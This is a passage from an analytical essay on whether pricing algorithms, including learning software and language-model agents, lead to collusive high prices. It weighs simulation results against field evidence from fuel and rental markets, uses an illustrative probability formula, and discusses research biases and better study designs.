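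But none of the five cases matches what the researchers simulated. The Swedish stations used software that Friberg classes as AI, meaning it experiments and learns, but none of their competitors had similar software. In the other cases, the software is unknown or appears not to learn by trial and error. The field evidence therefore tests the broader claim that pricing software of some kind raises prices when competitors use it.

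### A simulation result is a conditional forecast

Bichler and colleagues consider collusion in a simple simulated market a strong indicator that it may also occur in more complex settings. They argue that if it does not arise in the simple market, it may be even less likely in a more complex one.

A simple simulated market can overstate how much deployed pricing algorithms will coordinate, because it can make coordination easier than it would be in reality. For example, high prices mostly disappeared when trained programs met new partners, or when they could not see rivals' prices and changed their own at different times. A simple market can also understate coordination by leaving out a route to high prices, such as a common provider that sets prices for both sellers.

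A simulation estimates how likely high prices are if certain conditions hold. To forecast how often learned coordination will occur in real markets, we also need the probability of each condition:

P(learned coordination) = D × R × T × L × S.

Here D is the chance that at least one seller deploys learning software, and R is the chance that its rivals then do the same. T is the chance that the programs have enough time and data to learn, and L is the chance that people don't change the prices the programs set. The pricing simulations estimate only S, the chance of high prices once all of this has happened.

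The numbers below are illustrative guesses for markets with two sellers, although some draw loosely on the field cases. In one survey, vendors advertised 27 percent of repricers as self-learning. That figure is probably too high, so D is 0.2. In Germany, 490 two-station postcodes had at least one station that had adopted pricing software, and in about 100 of them both stations apparently had, so R is also 0.2 for independent programs.

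| Factor | Independent learning programs | One program from a common provider | Separately trained programs that no longer learn | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: at least one seller deploys | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R: the rival does too | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| T: enough time and data | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| L: people leave prices alone | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S: high prices result | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
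| Markets affected per 10,000 | 18 | 360 | 10 | 90 |

With independent programs, high prices are almost certain in the simulation but are forecast in only 18 of 10,000 real markets. Learning time matters most, because if every program had enough of it, T would rise from 0.1 to 1 and the forecast would grow tenfold, to 180 markets. Raising S from 0.9 to 1 would add only two markets. More simulations of two identical programs, however precise, would therefore barely improve the forecast.

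A common provider raises the forecast twentyfold, to 360 markets. Its ability to pool data from all its customers accounts for a factor of 5, selling to neighbouring competitors for a factor of 2.5, and having customers who rarely override the software for a factor of 1.6. RealPage's customers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of its recommendations. If the program coordinates in one of these markets, it will probably do so in many others, so the true number might be close to zero or much higher than 360.

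Training programs in advance saves time, but a program that has stopped learning usually fails to coordinate with a partner it did not train with, so S falls to 0.1 and the forecast drops to 10 markets. The result is different if the programs keep learning. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) reports that, in recent experiments, programs with pre-trained starting policies reached high prices much sooner than in earlier work. If S returned to 0.9, the forecast would be 90 markets.

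Language-model agents need hardly any time to learn, so adoption becomes the main constraint, and simulating their prices can't show how many firms will use them. If both D and R rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the forecast would grow ninefold, from 90 to 810 markets.

The formula covers only learned coordination. Fixed rules and mistaken estimates could raise prices in other markets, so the total number of markets with prices above the competitive level could be much larger.

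### Which markets researchers study

Researchers can study only markets with usable data, and regulators often collect that data because they already suspect a problem. According to Ezrachi and Stucke, the German government suspected that five companies dominated the fuel market before it required stations to report every price change. These reports later made it possible to study pricing software.

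The same reporting may also have made coordination easier. Ezrachi and Stucke cite an estimate that the reporting raised German petrol prices by 1.2 to 3.3 cents per litre, more than the 0.8 cents given in early drafts of the research on pricing software. In Chile, fuel margins rose by an average of 10 percent after stations had to post their prices on a government website. The markets with the best data are therefore often ones where sellers and their software can easily track each other's prices.

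Suppose that software raises prices in 50 of 1,000 markets. Regulators suspect 60 markets, including 30 of those 50. Researchers who study ten of the suspected markets will find an effect in about five and may conclude that software raises prices in half of all markets, when the true share is 5 percent.

The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists the German fuel market as a case of collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* says there is substantial evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice. That claim is reasonable for the markets economists have studied, but we can't infer from it how common the effect is elsewhere.

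Journals may add to the problem if they publish striking results more readily. Suppose the true effect of pricing software is 0.2 cents per litre and each study has a standard error of 0.3 cents. About one study in ten would find a statistically significant increase, and the average estimate in those studies would be about 0.7 cents. If journals published only those studies, readers would think the effect was more than three times its true size. Studies that an authority commissions in advance are less prone to this problem. Friberg's Swedish study, which found lower margins, was part of a government inquiry.

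Pilot projects can mislead in the opposite direction, by showing lower margins even if widespread use would raise them. Friberg warns against concluding from the Swedish margins that AI pricing is harmless to competition. If 1 percent of stations adopt software at random, both stations will have it in only one neighbouring pair in 10,000. At 50 percent adoption, both will have it in one pair in four.

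### Better evidence from the field

Recording adoption dates would be the easiest improvement. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion: Economic research and policy implications* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers rarely observe when firms adopt pricing software. Friberg and Musolff had exact dates, while the main weakness of the German study is uncertainty about which firms used the software and when they adopted it. Records should also include the product, its version and whether a person can override it, because these determine R and L in the forecast.

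Access to the algorithms would help most in the apartment and battery cases, where it could show whether the software maximises joint profit or misjudges how customers respond. But reading the code may not be enough for a program that learns, since its behaviour also depends on its training. Investigators would need to run the trained program against copies of itself and against rivals' software, then force a price cut. The experiment with a commercial repricer on an online marketplace shows that outsiders can test real products this way, at least on a small scale.

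A staggered roll-out would provide the best evidence of cause and effect. A provider could switch on its software in randomly chosen markets first and compare their prices with those in markets that don't have it yet. It should randomise whole markets rather than individual sellers. If it chose half the sellers at random in 100 two-seller markets, both sellers would have the software in only about 25. The German results suggest that a useful trial would assign no adopters to some markets, one to others and two to the rest. Such a trial could harm customers if prices rose, and few providers would volunteer for it. Withdrawing software or data in stages would carry less risk, and a court or regulator could include this in a settlement like RealPage's.

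### Better simulations

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* and *MiniCorp* both recommend comparing simulations with real markets. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the gold standard is predicting market data that the simulation has not used. Pricing researchers have hardly tried this, because they usually compare simulations with field results after both are known. The limits on RealPage's use of recent private data offer an opportunity to try it. A team could forecast how much rents will change in the affected buildings and publish the forecast before looking at the figures.

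A forecast can be a ranking instead of a single number. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) suggests checking whether a simulation ranks competing systems in the same order as a real market does. For pricing software, researchers could rank local markets by expected price rise. The German results pass a crude version of this test, since margins rose where both stations adopted the software but not where only one did.

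*MiniCorp* also warns of "simulator overfitting", in which agents learn regularities that exist only in the simulated market. The pricing programs that failed with new partners are a clear example, so a test should include unfamiliar competitors and irregular timing. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market for AI agents, could host such tests before firms deploy their agents. In 2017, Ezrachi and Stucke proposed a similar "incubator" in which competition officials could try out measures against tacit collusion.

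Simulated people may also behave differently from real ones. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to repeat experiments originally run with people, and the expected effects appeared less often when several agents interacted. In one experiment, some agents were supposed to learn about a product from better-informed customers, but with some models, the informed customers' behavior did not give the others useful signals. A simulated pricing manager who never overrides the software could distort a forecast in the same way.

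*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends multiplying a simulation's estimates by a safety factor to allow for what the simulation may have missed. If a simulation predicts that 1 percent of markets will be affected and the factor is 5, a regulator would prepare for 5 percent. The factor should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. The pricing cases support this approach only in part. The simulations already overstated the size of price rises, so multiplying their margins would make the forecast worse. More seriously, they left out the common provider, and a multiplier can't correct for a missing route to high prices.
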